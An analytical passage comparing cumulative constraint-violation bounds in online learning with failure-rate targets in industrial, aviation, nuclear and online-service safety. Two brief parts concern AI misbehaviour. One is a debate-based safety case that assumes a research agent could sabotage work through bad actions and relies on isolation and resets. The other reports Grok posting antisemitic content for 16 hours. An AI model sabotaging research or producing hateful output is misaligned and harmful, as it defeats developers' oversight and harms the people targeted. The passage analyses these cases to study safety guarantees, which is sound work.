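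An adversary does not have to rely on such a coincidence. The environment can force an expected violation of half the cap at a round of its choice, so it can cause an expected harm of 500 in a single heavy round. A system that can recognize the heavy rounds and time its violations to fall on them could also cause the worst case.

### Multiplying the constraint by its weight

The obvious fix is to replace the constraint function $g_t$ with $w_t g_t$. The safe actions stay the same, and the positive-part sum of the new constraints equals the harm $H$. Any algorithm that bounds this sum therefore bounds the harm, provided that the learner knows each weight by the time it updates.

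Multiplying a constraint by 1,000 also multiplies its steepness by 1,000. The published bounds are proportional to the largest steepness $G$, so a limit of 1,000 on the total violation becomes a limit of 1,000,000 on the harm. The original bound is tighter, since it already limits the harm to 500,500.

Reweighting can make the learner behave worse. In the one-variable example with cost $-x$, Sinha and Vaze's settings led to a burst of about 30,400 rounds at $x = 1$ without reweighting. Those settings scale down violations in proportion to the largest possible one, which is 1,000 after reweighting, so a full violation in an ordinary round adds only 1/2,000 to the tally instead of 1/2. Even if the learner plays 1 in every round, the tally ends at 750. It would have to reach about 1,386 for the penalty to outweigh the cost in a heavy round, and far more in an ordinary round. The learner therefore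 stays at 1 for all million rounds, and the harm reaches its maximum of 1,499,500.

An algorithm can instead adapt to the size of each round as it comes. The bounds in *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2023) depend on $S_T$, a running sum of squared size terms, rather than on the largest term alone. If we use the weights as the sizes, $\sqrt{S_T}$ is about 22,400 in the running example, compared with 1,000,000 if every round had the largest weight. But the violation bound also contains the term

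$$T^{1/4}\,S_T^{\beta/2 + 1/4},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1/2, and lower values reduce violation at the price of more regret. With $\beta = 1/2$, this term is about 708,000, again more than 500,500. The bound also covers only the cancelling sum. With weighted constraints, an average slack of 0.5 in the ordinary rounds would offset full violations in all 500 heavy ones.

A weight is much more useful if the learner knows it *before* acting. A learner that also knows a safe action can play it in all 500 heavy rounds. When losses vary by at most 1, this adds at most 500 to the regret, which is small next to the regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ that the learner already accepts.

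If the learner knows no safe action, a designer could run a separate copy of the algorithm for the heavy rounds. An ideal bound of $\sqrt{500}$ would then limit those rounds to 22 full violations. But Sinha and Vaze's actual bound for 500 rounds is about 680, which would allow a full violation in every round.

### Violations that end the process

Weights still assume that harms add up and the run continues. Some failures end it, such as a fatal crash or a bankruptcy. Suppose a violation of size $v$ ends the process with probability $pv$. The probability of surviving all $T$ rounds is then

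$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - p v_t) \approx \exp\Bigl(-p\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\Bigr),$$

and the approximation is good when each $pv_t$ is small. The next table uses $p = 0.01$ and a schedule whose total violation is $\sqrt{T}$.

| Horizon | Total violation | Average violation | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

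The average improves by a factor of ten from each row to the next, while survival goes from likely to almost impossible. A smaller $p$ only delays this. With $p$ at one in a million, the probability of surviving a million rounds is 0.999, but it still tends to zero as the horizon grows.

The probability of survival stays above a fixed positive level at every horizon only if the total violation stays bounded, but slow growth can still be good enough in practice. If the total is $\ln T$, the probability of survival is about $T^{-p}$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 0.87 after a million rounds and falls to one half only after about $10^{30}$ rounds.

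In this model, the timing of the violations doesn't affect the chance of reaching the horizon, but a failure early in the run loses nearly all of it. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study this effect in a bandit problem where the learner starts with a fixed budget and must stop when its losses use up that budget. One of their examples is a medical trial that stops when patients' outcomes fall below a threshold that an ethics committee sets beforehand.

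Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment in the early rounds, when a small budget is most at risk. Even the best option can lead to ruin. If it wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1, a learner that starts with a budget of 5 and always picks it is ruined in about 13% of long runs. A learner that hasn't found the best option yet faces additional risk, and if it is ruined early, it loses reward proportional to $T$. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can keep regret sublinear in every such problem when regret includes the losses from ruin. They instead look for policies that nobody can improve in one problem without making them worse in another.

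A violation total has no term for ruin. A system that has crashed commits no further violations, so its total stops growing and its average per round keeps falling. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains a similar flaw in some definitions of optimal behavior in reinforcement learning. These definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap with no reward therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

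Cohen and colleagues study agents whose shortfall from this optimum tends to zero, at least on average, in every environment with computable probabilities. Like the bandit learners that Dann and colleagues studied, such an agent can't permanently give up on any course of action, so it explores less and less often but never stops. If chances to destroy itself keep arising, each with at least some fixed probability of success, it eventually takes one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point where such chances no longer arise, which they call incapacitation. They assume that no course of action gives near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. They also assume that the agent rules out no computable environment in advance, so the result need not apply to a learner with reliable prior knowledge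 of the danger.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Without prior knowledge, a learner has no safe way to find out which actions are fatal. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the learner can only guess. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the learner a *mentor* who shows what they would do in the current situation.

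In their model, the learner sees an input $x_t$ in each round and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes a payoff, because in reality we see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

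Plaut and colleagues require the *total* regret to tend to zero as the horizon grows, which they call subconstant regret. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the learner gradually becomes independent. Their central assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

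$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions tends to 1, so in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. They prove this by dividing the inputs from 0 to 1 into many small sections and choosing the correct action in each section independently, so advice about one section doesn't help the learner in another.

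Suppose there are a million rounds, about 31,600 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The learner has advice for at most 3% of the sections and picks the wrong action about half the time in the rest. A wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, and the average risk over all rounds is about four in a million. Yet the learner has only about a 2% chance of surviving the run.

For a positive result, the learner also has to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues measure the class's size by its *VC dimension* or *Littlestone dimension*, two standard measures of how many different patterns of behavior it can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be random enough that no small set of them is too likely.

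Their algorithm controls the number of mistakes and the danger of each mistake separately. Hedge, a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, keeps disagreements rare. The learner also asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it plans to take. By local generalization, any remaining mistake then carries only a small risk.

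With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the algorithm makes on the order of 100 mistakes with a risk of at most $0.0001L$ each, for a total risk of about $0.01L$. Constants and logarithmic factors, ignored here, would raise this total more than tenfold. Risk only accumulates within a run, but the total can be smaller for larger $T$ because a run with a longer horizon uses a stricter distance threshold from the start.

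The learner needs a lot of help. Ignoring the same factors, the bound on the number of questions is $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for inputs with $n$ dimensions. For a million rounds, that is 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is, since the learner's survival probability approaches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to pursue an application for which no almost-always-safe mentor exists.

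*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), a follow-up paper, extends the approach to learners whose actions permanently change their situation. It compares the rewards on the learner's path with those on the path the mentor would have taken, so a learner that falls into a trap in the first round can have regret close to $T$. If a catastrophe has probability $\delta$ and loses up to $T$ in reward, the expected loss can reach $\delta T$, so the average loss per round is guaranteed to vanish only if $\delta$ does. Sublinear regret is a meaningful safety guarantee under this definition because it counts all the reward lost to a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

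A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the learner chooses in each round between abstaining, for a reward of 0, and following an existing policy, which gains at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. If the average distance between the inputs and familiar ones is infinite, acting in the first round regardless of the input can make the expected regret infinite. Many bandit algorithms do act this way, because they start by trying every action once.

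Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and it stops acting in parts of that region where evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its expected regret is sublinear when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But the learner gets no information when it abstains. If every input's distance from the familiar ones grows with the horizon, the learner can't safely test whether acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

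### When a vanishing average is enough

In many systems, no single decision matters much. If a recommendation service shows a user a bad film, it can show a better one tomorrow, so a sublinear total of violations is a sensible target. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over long periods matters. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it before the damage becomes serious.

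Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, and let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The goal is for the total value to be within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what an *aligned* model, one that acts as its developers intend, would achieve. With a million decisions, a delay of 100 and at most \$1 at stake in each decision, this gap is about \$100,000, or ten cents per decision. If one decision can cost \$1 million, the gap is \$100 billion. As with reweighting, the largest stake multiplies the entire bound.

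A system can be harmful even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano warns that conditions could deteriorate through many small changes that people do not understand. The positive-part sum would not include this damage if the constraint failed to describe it.

Some evidence suggests that most actions by current AI agents have low stakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and found that most were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions. But if 0.8% of a million rounds were irreversible actions, there would be 8,000 of them, so a violation bound of 1,000 would permit every full violation to fall on an irreversible action. Anthropic also cautions that the averages can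 hide the riskiest uses.

Developers can also make a setting low-stakes by design. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe even though it sometimes makes mistakes. The agent works in an isolated data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging the research takes at least $Z$ bad actions, and that retraining keeps the error rate low enough that $Z$ bad actions are unlikely in one period. They treat every error as if it did the worst possible harm, because they can't tell beforehand which errors the training would miss.

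Their regret bound is not sublinear, because even a well-trained agent still errs in some fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. It has the form

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

With $\rho = k = 1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the two terms are equal at a million actions, and at a hundred million the second is ten times the first. The sketch can tolerate this growth because the resets are meant to stop errors from accumulating across periods. The sketch would fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough to cause disaster, and Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to fall in that category.

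The argument also requires a limit on errors within each period, which a cumulative bound doesn't provide. If a million actions are split into 100 periods of 10,000, a total of 1,000 errors averages ten per period. That average is below $Z = 50$, but the bound permits all 1,000 errors to occur in the same period.

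## What do safety engineers demand, and how do they handle bad periods?

Safety engineers set a *failure-rate target*, the maximum acceptable probability or frequency of dangerous failure, based on the harm a failure would do. Most of these targets are averages, so on their own they permit clusters of failures, much as a cumulative violation bound does. Engineers in several industries therefore also limit how severe a bad period can get and how long it can last.

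### Four levels for industrial systems

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. A typical system closes a shutdown valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that engineers have to specify both what such a safety function does and how likely it is to work.

Only *dangerous* failures count toward the target, meaning those that stop the function from protecting anyone. A valve sticking open is a dangerous failure, whereas a valve closing for no reason interrupts production but usually harms nobody.

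The 2010 edition of the standard has four *safety integrity levels*, and the form of the target depends on how often the function has to act. PR electronics, a manufacturer of signal converters, draws the line at once a year. The target limits the average probability that the function fails when needed if the rate is below that line, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures if it is above. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, defines this hourly rate as an average over a specified period.

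| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A system that runs continuously at level 4 has at most one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years on average.

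A risk assessment sets the level according to how severe the outcome would be. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the company accepts an explosion at most once in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002, which requires level 3. If the worst outcome were a minor injury that the company accepts once in 2,000 years, the limit would be 0.005, which requires level 2.

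### The peak just before a test

A shutdown valve moves only in an emergency, so it can be stuck for months before anyone notices. Engineers look for such hidden faults with a *proof test* at regular intervals. If the valve fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it is already stuck $t$ hours after a test is about $\lambda t$. This probability rises in a straight line until the next test, drops to zero if the test and repair are perfect, and then starts to rise again. Over many test intervals of length $\tau$, the graph looks like the teeth of a saw, with

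$$\text{average} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{peak} \approx \lambda\tau.$$

Suppose a valve has a failure rate of two per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its average probability of failing when needed is about 0.0088, which meets the level 2 limit of 0.01. But the probability rises between tests, passing 0.01 after 5,000 hours and peaking at about 0.0175. For the last 43% of every year, the valve is therefore less reliable than level 2 requires on average.

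If dangerous pressure is equally likely at any time of year, the average gives the correct yearly risk. But if most emergencies come in winter and the company tests the valve each spring, the relevant figure is closer to the peak. As with the weighted rounds in the previous section, the average is misleading when the bad periods coincide with the times that matter most. Testing every 5,000 hours, or about every seven months, would keep the probability of failure below 0.01 at all times.

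Real tests also miss some faults. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for engineers, accounts for this. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the company never replaces the valve. The missed faults build up, so the probability that the valve fails when needed starts higher each year. In the tenth year, this probability averages about 0.025 and peaks at about 0.033, although the valve's failure rate has not changed.

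A second valve helps a great deal if either valve can stop the flow alone. Spacing out their tests, instead of testing both on the same day, lowers the peak further.

| Arrangement, each valve tested yearly | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 0.0088 | 0.0175 |
| Two valves, tests on the same day | 0.00010 | 0.00031 |
| Two valves, tests six months apart | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |

These figures assume that the valves fail independently. If both valves are tested on the same day and 5% of faults disable both at once, for example because the same dirt blocks them, those faults alone add about 0.00044 to the average. That is more than four times the figure for two independent valves, which is why the workshop also covers failures with a common cause.

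### One in a billion for aircraft

The corresponding US rule for large civil airplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule expresses its limits in words such as "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives order-of-magnitude numbers for these limits.

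| Severity | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins | $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | $10^{-9}$ or less |

The events counted here are *failure conditions*, which are dangerous states of the airplane, such as loss of pitch control, whatever combination of faults causes them. The average covers the whole operating life of all airplanes of the same type. In practice, manufacturers calculate the probability for a flight of typical length and divide it by that length in hours.

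The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the airplane's systems. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems. They then assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$ per hour.

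The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million flight hours. At exactly $10^{-9}$ per hour, one condition would occur about 0.09 times on average over the life of the fleet, but a hundred such conditions would occur about nine times in total. The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and keeps them because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

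A low calculated probability of failure is not enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure condition does occur, a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ does not make the design acceptable.

The guidance also prevents manufacturers from averaging a short period of high risk over a long flight. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, with a probability of $10^{-8}$ per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be $10^{-9}$ per hour, which would be acceptable. The FAA instead has manufacturers divide the probability for the flight by one hour, which gives $10^{-8}$ per hour, so the design fails the requirement.

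The probabilities are meant for faults that occur at random, such as a broken wire. For mistakes in design or software, the FAA relies on *development assurance*, a systematic check of how the manufacturer specifies, builds and tests a system, because nobody can test every state of a complex system. The opening burst of a multiplier algorithm resembles a design mistake more than a random fault, because it happens when the algorithm works as intended, and every copy that starts in the same situation produces it at the same time. Comparing the algorithm's violations with a hardware failure rate therefore favors the algorithm.

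### Flights that start with a hidden fault

An airplane can also carry a hidden fault from one flight to the next. Suppose two locks keep a thrust reverser, which slows the airplane after landing, from opening in flight. Opening it in the air would cause a crash, but this happens only if both locks fail. The first lock can fail without any warning in the cockpit. If the probability that it has already failed is 1 in 1,000 and the second lock fails once per million hours, the average risk is

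$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The design meets the target for catastrophic failures. But on a flight that takes off with the first lock broken, the risk is $10^{-6}$ per hour, a thousand times the average. The lock stays broken until a mechanic finds it, so with an inspection every 1,000 flight hours and an average flight of 2.5 hours, up to 400 consecutive flights could take off in this state.

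Aviation regulators call this *specific risk*. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area-New Task* (2006) defines it as the risk under certain conditions, for example after a hidden failure, rather than the average risk. In the notice, the FAA asked a working group to develop consistent criteria because different teams had recommended different ones. The group finished in 2010, European regulators adopted its recommendations in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024.

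The 2024 rule adds three requirements when two failures would together cause a catastrophe and at least one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden fault is present must be at most 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk must be at most about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. The next table shows four designs with the same average risk of $10^{-9}$.

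| Probability of the hidden fault | Risk per hour once it is present | Meets both numerical limits? |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-8}$ | no, the fault is present too often |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | yes |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | yes |
| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-2}$ | no, the remaining risk is too high |

The last design shows best why an average is not enough. It met the average target because very few flights would start with the hidden fault, but those that did would have a 1% chance of disaster every hour. The average target still applies alongside the two new limits, since a design that only just met those limits would have an average risk of $10^{-8}$, ten times too high.

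The method for calculating the hidden-fault probability is stricter than the one for the shutdown valve. The FAA multiplies the failure rate by the full time between inspections, which gives the peak of the saw-tooth. In one of its examples, a hidden fault occurs four times per million hours and inspections are 1,000 hours apart. The probability is 0.004, so the design fails, although it passes on average risk. Inspecting every 250 hours would reduce the probability to the limit of 0.001. If the limit applied to the average of the saw-tooth, inspecting every 500 hours would be enough.

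The FAA cites the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 as an example of a hidden failure followed by a second one. It later ordered a third lock for the thrust reverser system, so that a crash would require three failures. It also cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261, where a poorly lubricated part of the tail controls wore out and all 88 people on board died. An inspection interval reduces the risk only if mechanics do the work properly, so the new rule requires manufacturers to list the necessary inspections among the airplane's mandatory limitations.

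An earlier draft would have applied the limit of 1 in 1,000 much more widely, including to hidden faults that cause harm only when combined with several others. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome even for systems with many layers of protection. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one acceptable method among others. It also exempted a system from the general duty to eliminate or shorten hidden failures if the system meets the average targets even assuming the hidden fault is present.

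The FAA stopped relying on probability estimates for jammed flight controls. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were improbable enough, so they must now assume that a jam happens and show that the airplane can still land. The only exception is a jam just before touchdown, when there is no time to recover. For those jams, the manufacturer must make the risk as small as practical.

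### Temporary risk at nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant, risk rises whenever a backup pump or generator is out of service for repair. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a *core damage frequency* of $10^{-4}$ per reactor per year as a benchmark. Core damage means that the fuel is severely damaged by overheating. The benchmark is $10^{-5}$ per reactor per year for accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. Both figures are yearly averages, so a plant could meet them and still have a few very dangerous days.

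The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 therefore looks at each repair separately. It multiplies the temporary increase in core damage frequency by the time the equipment is out of service:

$$(\text{frequency during the repair} - \text{normal frequency}) \times \text{duration}.$$

The NRC generally considers the added risk small if the increase in core damage frequency, multiplied by how long it lasts, is below one in a million. Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per year, and it rises to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ while a generator is out of service. The increase is $10^{-4}$ per year, so the repair can take up to about 3.7 days. If the increase were ten times as large, the limit would be just under nine hours.

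This allows a very high risk for a very short time. Under industry guidance for managing maintenance, operators should also limit the peak by thinking carefully before they deliberately enter any state with a core damage frequency above $10^{-3}$ per year. A plant could repeat a short repair many times, so the NRC checks the effect on the yearly average too. Ten repairs in a year that each add a risk of one in a million would together add $10^{-5}$. Operators must also avoid taking other important equipment out of service at the same time.

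These rules combine a limit on the average with limits on individual bad periods. A cumulative violation bound limits only the average.

### Error budgets for online services

Operators of online services often promise something like 99.9% availability over 30 days. The remaining 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes, is the *error budget*. A service meets this target if it fails one request in a thousand all month, or if it goes down completely for 43 minutes and works perfectly the rest of the time.

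The length of the window determines how long a single outage can be. A 99.9% availability target allows 86 seconds of downtime over a day and almost nine hours over a year. The limit also depends on whether the operator counts minutes or requests. If an outage occurs when traffic is three times the average, a 30-day budget that counts failed requests runs out after about 14 minutes.

Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) recommends watching the *burn rate*, the speed at which a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. With a target of 99.9%, a complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. The workbook suggests three alarms for this target.

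| Burn rate | Measured over | Share of the budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | call an engineer immediately |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | call an engineer immediately |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | open a ticket |

In a complete outage, the service reaches the first threshold after about 52 seconds, which leaves 42 minutes to fix the problem before the budget runs out. Problems that use up the budget slowly set off only the later alarms. Once a team has used up its budget, Google's example policy stops new releases, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target. This makes sense because changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's earlier handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016).

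Unused error budget does not carry over. A service that has run perfectly for a year still has only 43 minutes of allowed downtime for the next 30 days. Under an anytime violation bound, by contrast, each additional safe round lengthens the burst of violations that the bound permits.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

AI systems can also have short periods of very bad behavior. On July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, apologized and blamed an update to code that feeds into the bot, which it described as separate from the underlying language model. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). It also said outdated code had made the bot susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones (Engadget, *Grok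 team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Ticong (2025), in *Grok's Meltdown*, also reports 16 hours, but the explanation and the duration both come from xAI.

Sixteen hours is 0.18% of a year. If xAI had promised acceptable behavior 99.8% of the time over a year, this incident would have fit within the 17.5 hours allowed. The same promise over 30 days would have allowed only 1.4 hours, about one eleventh of the incident's length. Not every reply in those 16 hours was harmful, so the share of harmful replies over the year could be much smaller than 0.18%.

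An ordinary availability alarm would not have detected the hate speech, because the chatbot was still answering. The operator would need a separate measure of harmful content. The harmful replies were also not independent failures, because one change affected the bot's behavior until xAI removed it. A low rate of harmful replies in earlier months was therefore little protection.

The violation bounds from the previous sections easily allow such an episode. At one round per second, Sinha and Vaze's bound permits about 419,000 full violations over a year, where a full violation is the largest possible and counts as 1. Sixteen hours of uninterrupted full violations would total 57,600, or about 14% of that.

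## How long would a vanishing average take to meet such a target?

Failure-rate targets and cumulative violation bounds both limit averages, so we can calculate when a bound would reach a target. If the total violation over $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, the average per round is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$. This average is at or below a target $r$ once

$$T \geq \left(\frac{C}{r}\right)^2.$$

With $C = 1$ and a target average violation of one in a billion per round, $T$ is $10^{18}$ rounds. At one round per second, that takes about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The bound permits a billion full violations over that time.

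### Slower growth, shorter waits

The wait is much shorter if the total grows more slowly. This table gives the number of rounds needed, and the time they take at one round per second, for three growth rates, all with a constant of 1.

| Target per round | Total of $\sqrt{T}$ | Total of $T^{1/3}$ | Constant total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^6$ (11.6 days) | $3.2 \times 10^4$ (8.8 hours) | $10^3$ (17 minutes) |
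| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{12}$ (32,000 years) | $10^9$ (32 years) | $10^6$ (11.6 days) |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{18}$ (32 billion years) | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ (1 million years) | $10^9$ (32 years) |

Realistic constants make the waits longer. With the formula of Sinha and Vaze, the 32 billion years grow by a factor of about 46,000. The two-dimensional bound of Balasundaram and colleagues has a constant of 4, which turns a million years into eight million. A better proof for the same algorithm could shorten that wait only to about $10^{12}$ rounds, or 32,000 years, ignoring constants, because their lower bound on its total violation is of order $T^{1/4}$.

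In higher dimensions, the trade-off that Sinha and Vaze proved in 2025 lets a designer get violation of order $T^{1/3}$, but regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$. After $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ rounds, regret would be about a billion instead of 5.6 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The last column is realistic mainly for constraints that never change. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) lists constant bounds as the best known for such constraints.

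These figures are the times at which a proof would guarantee the target. The system may meet the target much sooner, but an engineer would need some reason other than the proof to believe that it had.

### Targets per hour

Most targets for continuous operation are per hour, so the number of decisions per hour matters. With $n$ rounds per hour, the average violation per hour is at most $nC/\sqrt{T}$. This falls to an hourly target $r$ after $(nC/r)^2$ rounds, which take

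$$\frac{nC^2}{r^2} \text{ hours}.$$

Faster decisions therefore make the target harder to meet. If a learner acts 3,600 times as often, the total violation permitted over a given number of hours grows by a factor of 60.

The next table uses $10^{-5}$ per hour, the loosest of the hourly limits for industrial systems in the previous section.

| Decisions | Total of $\sqrt{T}$ | Total of $T^{1/3}$ | Constant total of 1 |
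|---|---|---|---|
| One per day | 48,000 years | 740 years | 11.4 years |
| One per hour | 1.1 million years | 3,600 years | 11.4 years |
| One per second | 4.1 billion years | 217,000 years | 11.4 years |

Speed makes no difference in the last column because the total is the same however many rounds fit into an hour.

This calculation treats each violation as a separate event, which suits a robot arm that can strike a worker in any round. A motor that slowly overheats is different, because the damage depends on how long the current stays too high. If we account for duration by dividing each violation by $n$, the wait becomes $C^2/(nr^2)$ hours, and more frequent decisions shorten it. At one decision per second, the wait falls from 4.1 billion years to about 320.

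### Fleets

Running many machines shortens the wait only if they learn from each other. If $M$ machines learn separately, each can have a total violation of up to $C\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so the average per round on each machine is still up to $C/\sqrt{t}$, and the wait is as long as it would be with one machine.

If the machines act in turn and immediately share what they learn, they form a single learner that has completed $Mt$ rounds. The average is then at most $C/\sqrt{Mt}$, so the wait is $M$ times shorter. For a thousand machines with $C = 1$, it falls from 32 billion years to 32 million. After a million rounds each, the fleet's total violation is at most about 31,600, compared with a limit of a million without sharing.

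The machines in a real fleet act at the same time, which can cancel this advantage. Suppose they all run the same policy, and a change in the law or a region-wide storm imposes a new constraint on all of them in the same second. Each machine violates the constraint before any of them can warn the others. If every new constraint arrives this way, the fleet's total violation is $M$ times that of one machine, and sharing does not reduce it. Sharing helps most when machines meet a new hazard at different times. It also requires at least one action that is safe for every machine in every round.

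### The first years of service

A safety target applies from the day a system enters service, so the system has to meet even an average target within its operating life. An airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90,000 flight hours. At one decision per second, this is 324 million rounds. A bound of $\sqrt{T}$ then permits 18,000 full violations, an average of one every five hours. The aviation target for a catastrophic failure condition is one per billion flight hours.

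Some researchers never intended cumulative bounds for limits that must hold at every instant. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, assume that such limits are already part of the action set, which the learner never leaves. They use cumulative bounds only for limits on long-run averages, such as an advertiser's budget.

### From amounts to failures

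Targets are stated in terms of the number of failures, but a violation bound limits the total size of the violations. If any excess counts as a failure, however small, the bound does not limit how many failures occur.

A *safety margin* lets a bound on total violation also limit the number of rounds with violations. The designer gives the learner the stricter constraint $g_t(x) + m \leq 0$, so the learner breaks the real constraint only if it exceeds the stricter one by more than $m$. By the earlier counting rule, this can happen in at most $B/m$ rounds, where $B$ now bounds the total violation of the stricter constraint. In the running example, the learner could fail in every one of a million rounds without a margin, but a margin of 0.1 limits it to 10,000 failures.

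Even so, the wait for a target on the *number* of failures is longer than the wait for the same average amount. The failure rate is at most $C/(m\sqrt{T})$, which falls to $r$ after

$$T = \left(\frac{C}{mr}\right)^2$$

rounds. A margin of 0.1 therefore makes the earlier waits for a total of $\sqrt{T}$ a hundred times longer. A larger margin shortens them but costs more.

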